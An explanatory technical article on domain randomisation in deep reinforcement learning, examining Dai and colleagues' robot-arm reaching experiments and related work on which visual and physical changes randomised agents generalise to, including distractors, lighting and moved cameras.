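# Domain randomisation in deep reinforcement learning: which visual and physical changes it helps agents generalise to, and which it does not

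## What is domain randomisation, and how is generalisation beyond it tested?

Domain randomisation trains an agent, usually a robot controller, in a computer simulation whose properties change at random from one run to the next. These might include wall colour, lamp position, table friction and object weight. The aim is an agent that still works outside the simulator, or in other conditions that differ from its training. Researchers have used the technique on robot arms, drones, walking robots and humanoid hands. It is less clear how widely the resulting agents generalise. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained with random colours and textures could handle unfamiliar objects in the scene but mostly failed when the camera moved.

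### Training in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each timestep it receives an observation, such as a camera image, picks an action, and then receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions; in deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. In the reaching task that Dai and colleagues used, the robot arm receives a reward of 1 for getting within 10 cm of a target's centre and 0 otherwise, so a higher return means reaching the target more often and sooner.

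Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) write in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that learning this way can require millions of samples, and that gathering them on a physical robot might take thousands of hours. Random exploration on real hardware can also be dangerous. Training in a simulator avoids both problems, but simulators don't match the real world exactly, a difference called the reality gap. Real gears have slack, real parts bend and wear out, and rendered images lack the richness and noise of real ones. Simulators also often underestimate friction, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to move the real robot at all, as Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*.

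One way to deal with an inaccurate simulator is to measure the real robot and tune the simulator until the two agree (system identification). This is slow and error-prone, and tuning cannot correct for effects that the simulator leaves out. Another way is to continue training on the real robot. Domain randomisation instead accepts the inaccuracy and trains a policy in many inaccurate versions of the simulator, in the hope that a policy that performs well in all of them will also work on the real robot without further training there (zero-shot transfer).

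### The objective

Muratore and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \theta, \xi)}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the policy network and ξ for the list of randomised parameters, such as table friction and lamp height. The designer chooses the distribution p(ξ), which is often uniform over an interval for each parameter, called its training range. The trajectory τ is the record of one episode, with state s_t, action a_t and reward r(s_t, a_t) at each timestep t, up to T steps. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The symbol 𝔼 means an average. The inner average is over the randomness within one simulator (where the episode starts and which actions the policy picks), and the outer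 one is over simulators. Domain randomisation adds only the outer average, so fixing ξ at one value gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

In practice, the training program draws a new ξ at the start of each episode, runs the episode, updates the policy and repeats. Muratore and colleagues call this the most common approach and note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every timestep makes training noisier and can break the physics. In their example, the cubes in a stack change size at every step, so they lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves for no physical reason. Redrawing colours does not cause this problem, and Dai and colleagues did so at every timestep. A later paper, *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026), treats a much simpler problem, a linear system with a quadratic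 cost. It proves that drawing fresh systems at every update converges to the best controller, provided the range is narrow enough and training starts from a controller that stabilises every system in it. The proof does not cover deep networks that read camera images.

Since J is an average, a policy can score well while failing badly in some environments. Suppose policy A succeeds 95% of the time on nine-tenths of the friction values and 10% of the time on the slipperiest tenth, while policy B succeeds 80% of the time on all of them. A has the higher J because it averages 86.5%. Classical robust control would pick B because it designs for the worst case, which Nguyen-Le and Matni say often makes it over-conservative. EPOpt is one compromise, which trains only on the worst-scoring fraction of the sampled environments. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao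 and colleagues (2018) compared EPOpt with plain training on varied environments in simulated control tasks, and plain training generally did better.

The formula also has no term for any simulator that p(ξ) leaves out, so training does not directly optimise how the policy behaves there. If the policy works there anyway, that is a by-product of what the network learned inside the range, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

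### From noisy simulations to random textures

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved small neural networks in simulation to steer a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and then loaded them onto the real robot. The simulation had either no noise, the level of noise they had measured on the robot, or double that level, and they ran evolution five times at each level for each of two tasks. They then marked out of 10 how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. Networks evolved with the measured level of noise scored highest on both tasks. They averaged 8.0 for obstacle avoidance, compared with 6.2 for no noise and 6.8 for double noise, and 7.8 for light seeking, compared with 5.6 and 5.4. The marks were subjective and there were very few runs. One controller from the noiseless simulation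 circled the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which no real robot can do. One from the double-noise simulation needed the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold, and it jittered from side to side on the real robot.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains why domain randomisation has to do more than add noise. Evolution can exploit noise that is always present, because it is a reliable feature of the simulator, so the simulation has to vary between trials. Jakobi argued that features the simulator gets wrong or makes up should vary so much that a successful controller ignores them, while features the controller needs should vary a little, so that it tolerates errors in how they are modelled. In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction.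 The simulation had only two straight corridors and no junction. Jakobi randomised the sensor readings wherever this simplification made them inaccurate, along with the corridor's width (13 to 23 cm) and length and the robot's starting angle. The evolved controllers worked in a real maze. Jakobi also noted that with too much variation, no successful controller evolves.

Muratore and colleagues cite this work as evidence that, contrary to common belief, domain randomisation predates deep learning. They consider the recent methods new because they change the simulator's parameters directly, though randomising the width of a corridor already looks very similar.

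Sadeghi and Levine (2016) brought the method to deep learning in *CAD2RL*. Using only rendered images, they trained a drone to avoid collisions indoors from single camera images. Wall textures, lights and furniture varied at random across nine model hallways, and the camera's height and orientation also varied during an initial training phase. The images were far from realistic, but the paper argued that wider variation is more likely to include something that captures the real world. In one university building, the real drone flew 164 metres with 6 collisions. A baseline trained only to predict free space had 13 over nearly the same distance. Both were trained on the same simulator, so the difference is evidence for the reinforcement learning but says little about randomisation. A side experiment tested randomisation more directly by having networks mark free space in 620 real images. The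 network trained on random textures and lighting beat those trained on fixed ones, as well as one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings. In another flight, the drone crashed into a reflective glass door, which it had never encountered in training.

Tobin and colleagues popularised the term a few months later. Their network was an object detector trained on labelled images, not a reinforcement-learning policy: it took one image of a table and returned the coordinates of an object on it. For every training image they randomised

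- the number and shape of distractor objects (irrelevant items on the table), from 0 to 10 of them
- the position and texture of all objects on the table
- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot
- the position, orientation and field of view of the camera
- the number of lights, and their position, orientation and specular properties
- the type and amount of noise in the image.

The hope was that, given enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". On real photographs the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot using two of them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

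They also removed items from the list one at a time. Without distractors in training, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, even though the textures still varied. Without camera randomisation, the error on a lone object rose only from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. This comparison did not test whether camera randomisation helps when someone later moves the camera, because the camera stayed in one place for all the real photographs. The training range was also small, a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around roughly the right viewpoint, with up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of rotation. Randomising the camera within this range meant the researchers did not have to calibrate it carefully.

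### Looks and physics

Everything on that list except the objects' positions and the clutter concerns how a given scene looks to the camera. Visual randomisation varies what the camera records without changing the physics, while dynamics randomisation varies physical properties such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays. Some properties belong to both, such as an object's size, which affects its image and its weight.

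Physical and visual changes affect different parts of the mathematical model. Physical changes alter the transition rule P, which gives the next state from the current state and action. Visual changes alter the observation function Ω, which turns a state into an image. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to define visual generalisation exactly. A policy generalises visually if its expected return stays the same when Ω changes in ways irrelevant to the task, with P and the rewards fixed. The best action in any given state then stays the same, so a drop in return is a failure of perception. This holds only if the new image still contains what the policy needs, which it would not if the camera pointed at the ceiling. A change in dynamics, such as a more slippery table, may change the best action itself.

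So success with visual changes is weak evidence of success with physical ones, and vice versa. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split a step of interaction into five components (starting states, observations, execution of the policy, transitions and rewards) and argue that a claim of robustness should name the component and the change behind it. Results vary even among visual changes. On RL-ViGen, a benchmark they cite that covers appearance, lighting, camera views and more, no method was best across all tasks and categories.

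### Inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues provide the clearest test of the other distinction, between parameter values that training covered and values that it did not. Each of their six control tasks comes in three versions. The first keeps every physical parameter at its default. The second draws each parameter uniformly from an interval around the default. The third draws each from the two intervals on either side of that one, so every parameter falls outside the second version's range. Training and testing on the second version measures interpolation. Training on the second and testing on the third measures extrapolation, an out-of-distribution test. Standard algorithms interpolated fairly well but extrapolated less well.

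If a property never varies during training, any change to it falls outside the training range. To test generalisation beyond that range, Dai and colleagues randomised colours and textures during training, kept the lighting, surface reflectivity and camera fixed, and then changed those fixed properties in the tests.

Whether a real scene is inside the range is often impossible to say. The textures that Tobin and colleagues used were plain colours, gradients and checks, and a wooden table is none of these. A successful transfer to reality therefore leaves open whether the range happened to cover the real conditions or the network generalised beyond it. Tests within a simulator are less realistic but avoid this ambiguity, because the experimenter knows exactly what training contained and can change one thing at a time. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which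 the agent completes the task. (Being inside the range is no guarantee either: some of Dai's agents did worse on the simulator's plain default colours than on the random ones.)

### Two ways to sort visual changes

Dai and colleagues group their visual tests by how much of the image changes. Local changes, such as an extra object on the table, affect part of the image, while global changes, such as dimmer light or a moved camera, affect most or all of it.

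Changes can also be sorted by what happens to positions. An appearance change alters pixel colours and leaves every object where it was in the image. *Mask World Model* (2026), a study of robot policies trained by imitation, describes its shifts of texture, illumination and colour in these terms, as separate from the geometry of the task. A geometric change alters where things appear. If I(u) is the colour at position u in the image, an appearance change computes a new colour at the same u, while a geometric change fetches the colour from some other position w(u). (For a moved camera this is only approximate, as surfaces that were hidden can come into view.)

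| Change | Extent | Do objects already in view shift in the image? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor object | Local | No | Appearance |
| Dim light | Global | No | Appearance |
| Reflective table | Global | No | Appearance |
| Image noise | Global | No | Appearance |
| Moved camera | Global | Yes | Geometric |

A couple of the entries are debatable. A distractor adds something to the scene as well as recolouring some pixels, and a reflective table affects only the table's part of the image, so it is arguably not global. Dim light and a moved camera are clearer cases. Both are global, but only the moved camera displaces the target and the arm in the image. The two schemes therefore make different predictions about an agent trained on random colours. If the extent of a change causes the agent to fail, dim light should be about as damaging as a moved camera, but if displacement does, the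 agent should cope with dim light much better.

The table has no change that is both local and geometric. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies policies learned from demonstrations, describes a similar change. When the robot's base moves, an outside camera records the same scene with only the arm displaced. But the robot's own coordinates move with the base, so the change is not purely visual.

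Papers do not always classify changes this way. *VIGOR* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning method for visual generalisation, groups camera translations with changes of background, light and colour as "appearance-based" and calls only rotations "geometric". Every method it compares performs much worse under rotations. Translating the camera also shifts objects in the image, so translations and rotations are both geometric by the definition above.

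Changes in appearance can also severely reduce an agent's success. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that alters one visual property at a time. When it was used to test a standard agent, image filters cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.11, and lighting effects cut it from 0.82 to 0.16. The distance the agent travelled fell by only 12% and 21% respectively, so it was still moving through the level but usually failed to finish.

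## What happens when only colours and textures are randomised?

Dai and colleagues trained forty agents to reach for a red ball, twenty in a simulated scene whose colours and textures kept changing and twenty in a scene that always looked the same. They then tested all forty on changes that none had met in training, such as a second object in the scene, a dimmer light or a camera in a different place. Most users of domain randomisation vary as much as they can, but this experiment deliberately varied only colours and textures. Dai and colleagues note that an engineer could deal with any of the tested changes by adding it to the training, but they wanted to see how agents behave when nobody has done so. They released the work as a preprint in 2019, revised it in February 2020 and published a peer-reviewed version in *Neurocomputing* in 2022.

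### Two arms and a red ball

The agents controlled two simulated robot arms. Fetch is the arm of a wheeled research robot, and Jaco is an assistive arm. Fetch reaches for a ball on a table. Jaco's task is harder because the ball can appear anywhere in a block of space beside the robot, and the agent sets the speed of six joints instead of the direction in which the gripper moves. The Jaco arm also looks much the same all over, so it is harder to make out in an image.

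| | Fetch | Jaco |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ball can appear | 21 × 31 cm area of the table | 40 × 40 × 40 cm volume |
| What the agent controls | Gripper position, up to 5 cm per step in each of three directions | Speed of six joints, up to 0.6 radians per second |
| Proprioceptive readings | 30 | 18 |
| Ball positions in each test | 80 | 250 |

An agent sees the scene through one camera, as a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels, and must locate the ball from that image. Half of the agents also receive proprioception (the robot's own readings of its joint positions, angles and velocities). The others must also locate their own arm in the image. About seven times a second, the agent picks one of five settings for each thing it controls.

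A training episode ends when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the ball's centre, or after 100 timesteps. The discount γ is 0.99, so the reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.83 if the arm reaches the ball in 20 steps and 0.37 if it takes 100. In the tests, the arm has only 20 timesteps, or three seconds, which makes it less likely to reach the ball by chance.

The 10 cm margin is still generous, especially for Fetch. A circle of that radius covers almost half the area where Fetch's ball can appear. An arm that ignored the image and always moved to the middle of that area, at the height of the ball, would succeed almost half the time. For Jaco, the same strategy would work for about 6.5% of positions.

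All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. It maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.9,\, 1.1)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The advantage A_t measures how much better the outcome was after action a_t than the network had predicted. The ratio ρ_t is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Making a good action more likely raises L only until ρ_t reaches 1.1, and making a bad action less likely raises L only until ρ_t falls to 0.9, which discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. Two further terms, omitted here, train the network's predictions and encourage exploration. Randomisation affects learning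 only through the images.

The networks were small. Two convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in the image, fed a fully connected layer, followed by a memory layer (an LSTM) that carries information from one timestep to the next, and an output layer. The proprioceptive readings were added after the convolutional layers. Each agent trained for up to about 20 million timesteps, which would take five weeks on a real arm but took a day on one graphics card.

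The two robot arms, each with and without randomisation and with and without proprioception, made eight conditions. Each condition had five agents that differed only in their random seed. For the twenty agents with randomisation, the simulator drew new colours, textures and colour gradients for the robot, table, floor and background at the start of every episode and again at every timestep. The ball was always red. Starting positions varied for all forty agents, but the light, camera and physics never changed, and no surface was reflective.

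### The tests

Every test changes one thing in the simulator's default scene, which has plain, fixed colours:

- a yellow or a blue ball, the same size and shape as the target (yellow pixels contain red and green, while blue ones contain no red)
- a red cube, as wide as the target and the same colour
- dim light, with the main lamp's diffuse setting cut from 0.8 to 0 for Fetch and from 1.2 to 0.1 for Jaco
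- Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.25), added to the image
- a reflective table for Fetch or a reflective floor for Jaco, which mirrors the arm and, for Jaco, the ball as well
- a camera moved 20 cm along one axis
- an invisible arm, which is unrealistic but checks whether the agent needs to see itself.

These are the success rates of the agents with proprioception, averaged over the five agents in each condition and all the ball positions. "Fixed" and "random" describe the colours and textures during training.

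| Test | Fetch, fixed | Fetch, random | Jaco, fixed | Jaco, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default scene | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Yellow ball | 0.875 | 0.995 | 0.451 | 0.987 |
| Blue ball | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.914 | 0.991 |
| Red cube | 0.243 | 0.963 | 0.258 | 0.970 |
| Dim light | 0.325 | 0.983 | 0.587 | 0.442 |
| Noise | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.478 | 0.896 |
| Reflection | 0.570 | 0.985 | 0.618 | 0.946 |
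| Moved camera | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Invisible arm | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.916 |

The agents without proprioception had only the image to go on:

| Test | Fetch, fixed | Fetch, random | Jaco, fixed | Jaco, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default scene | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.650 |
| Yellow ball | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.281 | 0.640 |
| Blue ball | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.720 | 0.650 |
| Red cube | 0.775 | 0.913 | 0.274 | 0.636 |
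| Dim light | 0.467 | 0.893 | 0.874 | 0.473 |
| Noise | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.635 | 0.575 |
| Reflection | 0.447 | 0.972 | 0.734 | 0.429 |
| Moved camera | 0.008 | 0.093 | 0.394 | 0.141 |
| Invisible arm | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

### Distractors

The difference between training with fixed colours and training with random colours was clearest when the red cube was present. In that test, agents with proprioception reached the ball about 97% of the time if they had trained with random colours, but only about a quarter of the time if they had trained with fixed colours.

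Dai and colleagues infer that the fixed-colour agents had mostly learned to look for red. The tests with coloured balls support this for the Jaco agents. A yellow ball, which has a red component, cut their success rate to 0.451, while a blue one left it at 0.914. The Fetch agents were little affected by either ball, so they must have identified the target's colour more precisely, but a cube of exactly that colour misled them.

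Random colours probably help because they make redness an unreliable cue for finding the ball. When the table or the arm can turn red at any moment, an agent that reaches for anything red will often miss during training, while the ball's shape is always a reliable cue.

The fixed-colour Fetch agents handled the cube much better without proprioception (0.775) than with it (0.243). According to the paper, this is because an agent with no joint readings has to find its own arm by sight, and so develops better vision in general. The fixed-colour Jaco agents, however, scored about 0.26 with or without proprioception.

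### Light, noise and reflections

Randomising colours and textures helped agents generalise to some global changes, which affect much or all of the image. With a reflective table or floor, which changes a large part of the image, it raised the success rate from 0.570 to 0.985 for Fetch and from 0.618 to 0.946 for Jaco (both with proprioception). With noise, which changes the whole image, it raised Jaco's success rate from 0.478 to 0.896. Noise barely affected Fetch agents, whether or not they had trained with randomisation. The paper's conclusion that random colours and textures allow generalisation to local changes but do not reliably improve it for global ones is therefore too simple.

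In dim light, randomisation raised Fetch's score from 0.325 to 0.983 but lowered Jaco's from 0.587 to 0.442. With a moved camera, the randomised Fetch agents scored only 0.153, as expected if agents fail because objects shift in the image. The randomised Jaco agents scored 0.356 with a moved camera, much closer to their score in dim light, so their failures seem to depend more on the extent of the change.

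Sorting the tests by whether objects shift still fits the results better overall. Excluding the invisible-arm test, a special case, randomised agents with proprioception have twelve results, from six appearance changes on each of two robot arms. Eleven are above 0.89, and the exception is Jaco in dim light.

It is not clear why Jaco is the exception. The paper suggests that lower contrast or the target's new pixel values may confuse an agent with simple vision. It also notes that training never changed the light on the ball, but this was equally true for Fetch. The tests may also differ in severity. The Fetch agents could find the ball with the main lamp at zero, so their scene must have had another light source, and we can't tell from the lamp settings alone how dark each image was.

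Proprioception didn't help here either. The best Jaco score in dim light, 0.874, came from agents with neither randomisation nor joint readings. The paper again attributes this to agents developing better vision when they have to locate their own arm by sight.

### The moved camera

Moving the camera by 20 cm lowered success rates more than any other realistic change. The highest success rate in any group of agents was 0.153 for Fetch and 0.399 for Jaco. Randomisation helped Fetch slightly, raising its success rate from 0.000 to 0.153 with proprioception and from 0.008 to 0.093 without. For Jaco with proprioception, the rate fell from 0.399 to 0.356, but the error margins are 0.040 and 0.029, so the difference may be due to chance.

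An arm that always went to the middle of the target area could score close to half, and Fetch's scores are much lower. So once the camera had moved, the agents were still using the image rather than just guessing, and were going to the wrong place as a result.

Even without randomisation, Jaco agents reached the ball about 39% of the time. Dai and colleagues hypothesise that learning to reach in three dimensions produces a more general representation of space, but they did not test this. The comparison between the arms is also loose, because a 20 cm move may not shift the two cameras' images by the same amount.

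When the arm was made invisible, seven of the eight groups scored almost zero. These included all the fixed-colour agents with joint readings, which could in principle have done without seeing the arm. A transparent robot is also a very unusual image, which may itself have caused some of these failures. The eighth group, Jaco with randomisation and proprioception, scored 0.916. These agents got their arm's position from the joint readings and needed the camera only to find the ball, but they still scored just 0.356 when the camera moved.

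### Worse on plain colours than on random ones

The researchers were most surprised that Jaco agents trained with random colours and without proprioception often failed in the simulator's plain default colours. These agents reached nearly every ball when the colours were random, but only 65% in the default colours, where even the best of the five agents missed about a fifth of the balls.

Flickering colours did not cause the gap. In training, the colours had changed at every timestep, and in the default scene they stayed still, so the agents might have come to depend on the changes. But the gap remained when Dai and colleagues trained agents in scenes whose colours changed only between episodes.

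The gap disappeared with proprioception, where the Jaco agents trained with randomisation scored 0.991 in the default scene. Without proprioception, Fetch's score dropped only slightly, to 0.983. The agents therefore had serious trouble only when they had to find Jaco's uniform-looking arm by sight. This suggests they lost track of the arm, not the ball, because the ball looked much the same in both kinds of scene. The paper describes the result as overfitting to the randomised visuals.

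A policy trained this way may do poorly in the default scene, even though that scene is just one more set of colours. Training maximises the average return over all the random scenes, and those in which every surface is plain make up a tiny share, if they occur at all. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) describe this as a general weakness of domain randomisation. Citing earlier experiments, they write that it often produces policies whose performance varies widely between randomised versions of the environment, so a policy may do poorly in the version that matters.

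The low starting point also makes this group hard to compare with the others. With a reflective floor, for example, the fixed-colour Jaco agents without proprioception scored 0.734 and the randomised ones 0.429, so randomisation seems harmful. But the fixed-colour agents lost 26 percentage points from their default-scene score and the randomised ones lost 22, so by this measure randomisation seems slightly helpful.

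The same problem affects the camera test. The randomised agents lost 78% of the balls they could reach before, while the fixed-colour agents lost 60%. The paper reports the drops in percentage points, about 50 for the randomised agents and about 60 for the other Jaco agents, which makes the randomised agents sound the most robust. Dai and colleagues warn that comparing different agents is not straightforward, and rely more on how a single agent's score changes between tests.

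### When the distractor moves

The claim that random colours protect against distractors rests on tests with the distractor in one place. In a further check, the researchers took the best agent from each condition and put the yellow ball or the red cube in nine different places, on the table for Fetch and on the floor for Jaco. The results for the red cube were very different (these agents all had proprioception):

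| Agent | Cube in one place, average of five agents | Cube in nine places, best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, fixed colours | 0.243 | 0.35 |
| Fetch, random colours | 0.963 | 0.49 |
| Jaco, fixed colours | 0.258 | 0.20 |
| Jaco, random colours | 0.970 | 0.46 |

Agents trained with randomisation had almost always ignored the cube, but now they failed more than half the time. The benefit of randomisation shrank from 72 percentage points to 14 for Fetch and from 71 to 26 for Jaco. Without proprioception, the randomised agents scored 0.50 for Fetch and 0.41 for Jaco, compared with 0.44 and 0.18 for agents trained with fixed colours.

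The average score across the nine distractor locations is about half the score in the original test, which suggests that location matters. Dai and colleagues conclude that it has minimal impact because the standard deviations are low (about 0.10 for the randomised agents), but a low spread shows only that the nine locations gave similar results to one another.

An unlucky choice of agent cannot explain the gap. No agent can score above 1, so if five Fetch agents averaged 0.963 with the cube in its original place, the worst scored at least 0.815. For Jaco the minimum is 0.85. The cube may have been easy to ignore in its original place, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. The 2020 preprint does not explain the gap.

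Fetch's 0.49 is also less impressive than it looks. If the nine places were spread over the area where the ball could appear, an arm that always went straight to the cube would still end up within 10 cm of the ball about a third of the time. The fixed-colour agent's 0.35 is close to that score, and the randomised agent did only moderately better. Jaco's improvement from 0.20 to 0.46 means more, because its ball is usually well above the floor and an arm that went to the cube would rarely succeed by accident.

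The results with the yellow ball support the original claim better, at least for Jaco. With the ball in nine places, the agent with random colours and proprioception scored 0.91, compared with 0.45 for its fixed-colour counterpart. For Fetch the difference was smaller, 0.86 against 0.75. Random colours thus seem to protect well against an object of a different colour, but much less against one that matches the target.

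### Distractors on real robots and in real photographs

Same-coloured objects also caused errors in an experiment with much broader randomisation. Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, trained networks on labelled simulated images to estimate an object's position and orientation, without reinforcement learning. The images varied in texture, lighting and camera position and contained random distractors. On real photographs, the networks generally coped with unfamiliar cups, books and candles, but could miss the target when a distractor had the same colour. The paper shows examples of this failure but does not report its rate.

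Both studies made colour a useful cue for the network. Dai and colleagues always made the ball the same red, and Alghonaim and Johns kept the target's colour within 10% of its estimated real value. Tobin and colleagues instead gave the target random textures, so their detector could learn only its size and shape. Alghonaim and Johns note that this detector was still sensitive to whether its simulated training scenes contained distractors.

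A robot experiment contradicts the headline more directly, though it used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. In *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World*, James, Davison and Johns (2017) trained a network to copy simulated demonstrations of an arm picking up a cube and dropping it into a basket. They randomised the camera and light positions as well as colours and textures. On a real robot with a clear table, a version trained without distractors completed the task in all 32 trials. With distractors on the table, it reached the cube in 53% of trials and never picked it up. It often moved straight to the basket without trying to reach the cube.

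Adding random shapes to the training scenes raised the success rate with distractors to 75%. Most of the remaining failures happened when the cube was close to a distractor, so the network was still sensitive to the position of clutter even after training on it.

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) reports robustness to distractors as an added benefit of randomising the images. Using a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, a real robot picked up a red block with other blocks around it. This agrees with the results for reaching, but the training varied the viewpoint and lighting as well as the textures, so it does not show the effect of randomising colours and textures alone.

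The results may disagree partly because the tasks require different levels of precision. An agent that has to come within 10 cm of a ball can misjudge its position by several centimetres and still succeed, while a gripper has to be much more accurate. When James and colleagues shone a moving spotlight on their scene, the fully randomised network got within about 2 cm of the cube in 84% of trials but grasped it in only 56%. High success rates for reaching may therefore hide errors that would make a grasp fail.

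### One task, in simulation

Reaching is among the easiest tasks in robot learning, and researchers often use it just to check that a new method works. Dai and colleagues considered it rich enough for their purposes, and its simplicity makes failures easier to interpret. But their agents never had to grasp, push or avoid anything, and none controlled a real arm.

The networks are also small and old by current standards. A larger network, or one trained on more detailed images, might use random colours differently. *VIGOR*, from October 2026, compares nine methods on ten tasks under seven types of unseen visual change.

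Finally, each test used only one level of severity. The light was either normal or very dim, and the camera was either in its usual place or 20 cm away, which is twice the margin within which a reach counted as a success. The results therefore don't show whether a camera shift of 2 or 5 cm would have mattered.

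## Why do randomised colours not help when the camera moves?

An agent trained with random colours learns not to depend on particular colours. But if the camera stays in one place throughout training, the agent can still depend on the camera's position, which causes no problems until the camera is moved. Dai and colleagues give much the same explanation, saying they were not surprised that a moved camera and dim light caused trouble, because training had never changed the robot's position or the light on the target. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it shows only that such failures are possible. Noise and reflections were also missing from training, and most of the agents trained with random colours coped with them.

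### Varied cues and constant cues

Training compares policies only by the return they earn in the simulators it draws. Let k stand for the colours and textures, which vary, and c for the camera's position, which stays at c₀. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim p(k)}\left[R(\pi;\, k,\, c_0)\right]$$

where R is the expected return of policy π in one simulator. A policy that relies on a particular colour earns less under many draws of k, so training moves the network's weights away from it. A policy that relies on the camera being at c₀ loses nothing, because c₀ appears in every term. If policy A works only at c₀, policy B works wherever the camera is, and both reach every ball equally fast at c₀, then J(A) = J(B). The reward gives no reason to prefer B, so the outcome depends on which of the two the network learns more easily.

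Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of this argument about goals instead of camera positions. In one of their examples, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for the real goal of finding the cheese. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the real goal. Such mazes give no training signal against pursuing the proxy.

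Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and ε the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, the theorem guarantees that at least one policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy at deployment but does badly at the real task. It does not guarantee that training will find this policy. If the camera never moves during training, the equivalent of α is zero, so the condition always holds.

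They also prove that a different objective avoids the problem in the ideal case. An adversary picks the environments in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so an agent that always runs to the corner soon meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere. But the adversary can only pick environments the simulator can produce, so it could not expose a dependence on the camera if the simulator never moves the camera.

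Random colours seem to have this selective effect inside a network too. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied policies that learned seven simulated tasks by imitation. They measured how much a network's internal features changed when only the scene's appearance changed, and divided this by how much the features changed between different states of the task. Varying the surrounding textures and lighting in training cut this ratio from 0.216 to about 0.04. For changes in the target's colour, the same policies still had a ratio of about 0.16, which fell to 0.048 only when training also varied the target's colour.

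The policies trained with varied surroundings also lost 33 percentage points of success when the researchers displaced the target by 10 cm in the wrist camera's image. So a network can be nearly unaffected by the colour of a table and still depend heavily on where things appear. The feature measurements come from only one training run per task and policy type, and four moments from each task. Jiang, Liu and colleagues say the measurements are consistent with this interpretation but do not prove it.

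### A camera that moves sideways

A simple illustration shows how a fixed camera can become part of what a policy learns. (It is not a reconstruction of either robot's scene.) A camera looks straight down at a table from a height Z, at position c along one axis. A ball at position x on the table appears in the image at

$$u = \frac{f\,(x - c)}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length. In training c is always 0, so x = uZ/f, and the policy can learn this as a fixed conversion from pixels to places on the table. The joint readings give the gripper's position, and the policy moves the gripper to the x that it has worked out.

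If the camera then moves 20 cm, the ball appears at f(x − 20)/Z, so the policy calculates its position as x − 20. For a ball at 5 cm, it reaches to −15 cm. Every reach is 20 cm off, and the task allows an error of only 10 cm, so the policy fails unless the arm happens to pass near the ball on the way.

Another policy might look at both the ball and the gripper, and steer by the distance between them in the image. If the gripper is at position g, close to the table's surface, then

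$$\frac{Z}{f}\,(u_{\text{ball}} - u_{\text{gripper}}) = (x - c) - (g - c) = x - g$$

The camera's position cancels out, so this policy still works after the camera moves, as long as both objects stay in view. In training, the two policies make the same movements and earn the same reward.

Suppose the ball can lie up to 15 cm on either side of the centre. After the shift, balls between 5 and 15 cm appear where balls between −15 and −5 cm used to appear. For that third of the positions, the first policy has a well-practised response that is now wrong. Balls in the other two-thirds appear further to one side than any ball did in training. The edge of the table also moves in the image, which could in principle reveal the shift, but nothing in training linked a moved edge to a different action.

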